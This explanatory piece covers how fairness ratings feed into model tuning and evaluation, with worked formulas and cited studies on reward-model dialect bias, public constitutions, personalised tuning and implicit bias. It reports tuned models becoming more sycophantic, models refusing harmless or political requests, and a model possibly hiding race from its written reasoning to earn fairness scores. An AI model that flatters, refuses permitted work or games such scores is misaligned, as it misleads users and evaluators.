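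The standard for judging answers may change from place to place, so translating an American questionnaire isn't enough. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a set of safety tests in several languages, has raters who speak Malay or Tamil judge each answer twice, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness. They judge safety in light of local laws and social conditions, so raters in two countries can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer without either group being wrong.

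## Using fairness judgements to evaluate and tune models

Disagreement between raters matters more once a developer trains a model on their ratings. Training changes the model in whatever way raises the ratings, including ways unrelated to fairness, such as making answers longer or more flattering. High ratings are therefore weaker evidence of fairness after tuning than before it.

### From ratings to a tuned model

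Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable.

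A common formula links the scores r to the raters' choices:

P(rater picks X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer X and the other 30% choose Y because they find X unfair. The scores that best fit these choices differ by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The difference would be the same if the 30% had chosen Y for any other reason.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the pairs by minimising

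−log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

Here y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, π is the tuned model's probability of writing an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). The number β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If X and Y are the only possible answers and were equally probable at first, both methods end at the same place:

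| β | Probability of X if 70% of raters prefer it | Probability of X if 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |

Values near 0.1 are common. At that setting, the 30% who object to X would get Y about once in 4,800 answers.

A choice between two answers also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the raters instead score each answer from 0 to 1. Everyone gives Y 0.7, but the majority give X 0.8 and the minority give it 0.1. X now averages 0.59, so Y wins. If only 10% objected to X, its average would be 0.73 and it would win again. Averaging scores therefore protects a minority only if it is large enough or objects strongly enough.

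### Reward models and dialect

A reward model may also be less reliable for some people's language. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software rules to translate the texts into African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The reward models then picked the better answer about four percentage points less often, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN, but in the translated version it scored the refusal lower.

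All 17 reward models also gave the translated answers lower average scores than the originals. Part of this apparent penalty for the dialect may be for odd wording, since speakers of African American English had rated texts from one of the translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts written by people, nine reward models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, so they are a poor test too.

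Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models each question in both dialects, paired with the same answer. The differences in score were small, and their direction varied by subject. On average, answers scored higher with the mainstream English wording for questions about algorithms and with the African American English wording for questions about planning. Together, the two studies don't establish a general penalty for African American English. But Yang also found that language models answered about three percentage points fewer questions correctly when the questions were in African American English. People who write in it can therefore get worse answers even if the reward model doesn't consistently score either dialect lower.

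Mire and colleagues found that reward models favoured mainstream English replies even to prompts in African American English. They treat this as a harm, but also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. A counterfactual test can show whether prompts in both dialects get equally accurate answers, but the people who speak the dialects should decide which one the reply uses.

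### Principles chosen by the public

People can vote on written principles instead of choosing between answers. In Constitutional AI, a language model uses a list of principles, called a constitution, to choose between answers, and its choices replace many of the human ones. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained what they believe was the first language model whose principles came from a public process.

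They asked 1,002 American adults to vote on how a chatbot should behave and to add statements of their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

Consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

They kept the highest-ranked statements, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with 70% overall support can't reach that score. It scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if its opponents are spread evenly between the groups, and 0 if everyone in one group opposes it.

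This rule protects only the groups that appear in the votes. Suppose 10% of participants belong to an ethnic minority, are spread evenly over the two opinion groups and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement's consensus score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The rule also removes contested statements, so the constitution gives no guidance where people disagree most.

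The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models were about equally good at language and maths, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters also compared how harmful the models were, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one was rated slightly less harmful.

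The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model guesses from stereotypes. For example, a question may ask which of two people is lazy when the text gives no evidence about either. The correct reply is that there isn't enough information, so a model that declines more often will look less biased. The public model seemed to decline political questions more often. Its answers were two to three points less representative of every political group than the other model's, a gap that Huang and colleagues attribute to refusals. Its lower measured bias may therefore be partly due to caution.

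The caution didn't extend to every controversial subject. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. It is also unclear which principles caused the difference. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution.

### Tuning to individual users

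Personalised tuning could give Y to the people who find X unfair and X to everyone else. To test how much people gain from it, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study two years after they had rated models' answers. Each participant talked to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The first was the original, and the second was tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was tuned on those ratings too, but also used a short code learned from the participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

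| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from tuning on people's ratings, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. These are averages of overall preference, so they don't show whether people who disagree with the majority gained more, or whether anyone found the answers fairer. The versions with a description in the prompt used small models and simple instructions, and a leading model might make better use of one.

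Tuning also strengthened habits that people rate highly. GPT-5.4 scored the tuned versions, on scales from 1 to 10, as 0.5 points more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and 0.6 points more inclined to act like a friend. Their first replies were 71 characters longer. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. If people call an answer fair partly because it agrees with them, tuning on fairness ratings could also make models more sycophantic, but the researchers didn't ask about fairness in this experiment.

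Personalisation also conflicts with the loose counterfactual test, because the answers differ between users by design. A personalised model might tell a conservative and a liberal different things about who pays for tariffs, and each might rate their own answer as fair. A developer can limit this conflict by personalising length and tone while keeping factual claims the same.

### Scoring the reasoning behind a decision

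*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) used fairness judgements to weigh a model's reasoning without retraining the model. The researchers had four Llama models reason through 4,395 BBQ questions, which produced about 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled a step biased if it used a stereotype or assumed something about people because of their group, and it flagged 21% of the steps. The researchers then trained a small Fairness Reward Model to predict these labels.

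To make a new decision, a language model writes 32 separate lines of reasoning, each with its own answer. The Fairness Reward Model scores every step from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair), and the average over the steps is the line's score r. The line's vote then gets the weight

w = e^(r/τ) / (sum of e^(r/τ) over all 32 lines)

The answer with the most total weight wins. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much fairness counts.

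In one case, the model had to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. One line of reasoning cited the fact that he was a young Black man, ended in a prediction of high risk and scored 0.70. Another treated race as neutral, ended in a prediction of low risk and scored 0.93. Suppose 24 of the 32 lines of reasoning resemble the first and eight resemble the second.

| Temperature τ | Votes that one 0.93 line is worth | Low risk (8 lines) | High risk (24 lines) | Decision |
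|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 8 | 24 | High risk |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 11 | 24 | High risk |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 25 | 24 | Low risk |

At 0.01, one fair line would outweigh billions of biased ones, and combining many lines would lose most of its benefit. Hall and colleagues used 0.2 for most of their tests.

The evaluation used equalised odds and equal opportunity. For predictions of reoffending, the gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants shrank by 25% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy. For decisions about which online comments to remove, gaps linked to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%, and accuracy rose by about four points. For predictions of people's occupations from their biographies, the gender gap shrank by more than 20%. Prompting for fair reasoning also narrowed some gaps, but it made the decisions considerably less accurate.

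The method didn't improve every measure. With a Mistral model that hadn't been used to create the training data, the equal opportunity gap for reoffending was wider than under a simple majority vote, although the combined equalised odds gap was narrower. Still, these results show that judgements of individual passages can sometimes reduce a disparity between groups, even though the disparity isn't visible in any single passage.

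#### Where the labels and people disagreed

The judgements came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and matched people's only loosely. Three of the researchers labelled 100 steps each. They agreed with one another 88% of the time (average kappa 0.61) and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time (kappa 0.23). Hall and colleagues call the 75% agreement substantial, but two judges who each flagged 21% of steps at random would agree about 67% of the time.

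The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini made four recurring errors. It flagged as biased both harmless steps that merely named a group and reasoning that was incoherent. It missed bias that was only implied. It also accepted made-up details based on a stereotype, such as emotions that weren't in the original question.

The first error could be especially harmful if a developer trained a model on these scores, because the model could earn a high score by leaving race out of its written reasoning while race still affected its answer. Hall and colleagues avoid this by scoring the reasoning only after the model has written it, but they suggest using the scores in training as future work. They also expect the scores to miss biases that show up only in statistics.

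### Models that look fair to raters

Researchers still disagree about whether tuning removes bias or only hides it. None of these studies trained a model on fairness ratings alone, so the closest evidence concerns general safety tuning.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after such tuning. For the explicit questions, the researchers asked the model how far it agreed that, for instance, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". For the implicit questions, they had it pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the explicit statements and pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

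| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agreed with the biased statement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that tuning increased implicit racial bias. They suggest that the tuned model interprets "black" and "white" as colours, so the safeguards it learned for race don't take effect. But in that case, its answers may not be about race. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the tuned model's figure was 38.5%, below chance. The experiment shows that a model can pass a direct test and fail an indirect one, but it is weaker evidence that tuning made the model more biased against Black people.

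Other studies found no increase. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), explicit bias in a small Llama model fell to near zero as tuning went on, while implicit bias stayed about the same. The first experiments in *Aligning to What?* (2025) suggest that tuning on human feedback doesn't meaningfully change covert racial bias. A fall in openly biased answers is therefore poor evidence that a model's indirect bias has fallen too.

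The evidence on hedging and refusal is also mixed. The model with the public's constitution apparently declined more political questions, and *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety-tuned models refused harmless requests. But PRISM participants rated refusals lower, and tuning on their ratings lowered models' scores for taking a clear position by only 0.11 points on a ten-point scale. Tuning on ratings of overall quality therefore does little to encourage refusals. Tuning on ratings of fairness alone might encourage them more, since a refusal contains nothing that either side can call slanted.

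In theory, tuning could widen a gap that no reader can see, but this has not yet been shown. Suppose a chatbot can recommend either nursing or engineering, and 55% of raters prefer the nursing answer when the request comes from a woman, compared with 45% when it comes from a man. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula implies that the tuned model will recommend nursing to 88% of women and 12% of men. The 10-point difference among raters becomes a 76-point difference in recommendations, although each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. Real training is messier, and a researcher would have to measure the gap before and after tuning to find out whether it widens.

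### An evaluation that uses both kinds of evidence

The Australian government's guidance on *Fairness* already calls for both metrics and user feedback. Agencies should define fairness for their use of AI and document the definition, then choose matching metrics and set acceptance criteria. They should also test the system with diverse users and ask them how fair the outputs are. Agencies should be open to revising their definition in response, but the guidance gives no rule for when the metrics and the feedback disagree.

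#### State the criterion before testing

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, ask evaluators to specify three things: the harm or benefit, the factors that shouldn't affect who gets it (morally arbitrary), and the factors that may (morally decisive). A system is fair in their sense if, for any two groups s and s′ and any level d of the decisive factors,

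F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the benefit b. Equalised odds has the same structure, with actual qualification as the decisive factor.

For a chatbot that gives careers advice, the harm might be steering people towards lower-paid work. Gender, race and dialect would be arbitrary factors, while qualifications and stated interests would be decisive ones. Choosing these factors needs care, because a decisive factor can be a proxy for an arbitrary one. Truong and colleagues give the example of paid subscriptions, which seem a fair reason for better service but can exclude poorer users.

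The evaluator also needs a threshold, such as a difference of at most five percentage points in how often equally qualified women and men are suggested well-paid work. Truong and colleagues argue that offensive content in 1% of answers might be tolerable in a general assistant but not in mental health support. They examined three widely used measures of stereotyping and found that none had a clear threshold. All three were also based on the assumption that no difference between groups is ever justified.

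#### Decide what to compare and what to ask

Comparing groups works best for harms that appear only over many answers, and asking people works best for harms that depend on how people perceive an answer.

| Possible harm | What to compare between groups | What to ask people |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid suggestions for women | How often each gender gets a well-paid suggestion (main evidence) | Whether a gap of that size matters |
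| Errors or refusals for one dialect | Rates for matched questions (main evidence) | Which dialect the reply should use |
| Insults and stereotypes | How often each group gets them | What counts as one (main evidence) |
| Condescension | Whether one group gets more of it | Whether the tone is acceptable (main evidence) |
| Missing viewpoints | Which side loses out over many answers | Whether their own view appears |

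Detecting a five-point gap can take about 1,560 answers per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Few developers can collect that many for every harm, so Truong and colleagues suggest setting priorities by how common a harm is, how severe it is and whom it affects. Developers who have tuned a model on ratings also need to test it with new prompts and new raters. Otherwise the test may measure only how well the model learned to please the original raters. Developers also need to count refusals separately, because a model that refuses everyone will pass many comparisons.

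#### Recruit the people affected

Truong and colleagues say that annotators' backgrounds should reflect all the affected populations. A representative sample contains too few people from small groups to measure their judgements precisely. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of its members, and the margin of error for their answers is 22 percentage points. With 100 members, it falls to about 10 points. The evaluator can recruit extra members of small groups and give each a smaller weight when calculating the overall figure. The sample should also include people who rarely use chatbots.

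Simulated users are not yet an adequate substitute for real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, it picked that person's favourite of the four versions 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the set-up, compared with 25% expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also chose more predictable topics and avoided some politically sensitive ones, which matters for a test of fairness.

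#### Report who disagrees

An overall figure can describe very different situations. In this example, group B makes up a fifth of the raters.

| Share who find the answer unfair | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections spread evenly | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Objections concentrated | 15% | 90% | 30% |

The report should therefore give each group's result with its margin of error, the full spread of ratings and the main reasons for low ones. Some disagreements divide people by opinion rather than by demographic group, so the evaluator should also look for clusters in the ratings, as Huang and colleagues did with votes.

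#### When the criterion and the ratings conflict

If a model fails the criterion but gets good ratings, the developer should normally fix the disparity. The exception is when informed people, including those the disparity disadvantages, still reject the criterion for this use and the law allows the disparity.

If the model meets the criterion but people call it unfair, what the developer should do depends on their reasons. A complaint about a sneering tone points to a harm that the criterion doesn't cover, and the developer should add that harm to the test. If members of the affected group reject the criterion itself, the developer should revise it, record why and test new answers. Without that record, a developer could keep changing the criterion until the model passes.

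For answers X and Y, the developer would first find out who the 30% are and why they object. If they have spotted a false claim in X, the developer should remove it, even if the majority prefers X as written. If most of them belong to one group and X repeats an insult about that group, Y is the better answer. If X is accurate and they dislike the facts, the developer can change the wording but should keep the facts. If people in every group are divided over a question of value, a developer who trains the model on the majority's preference would be taking a side without disclosing it. The model could instead present both positions, or the developer could choose one openly and publish how each group voted.
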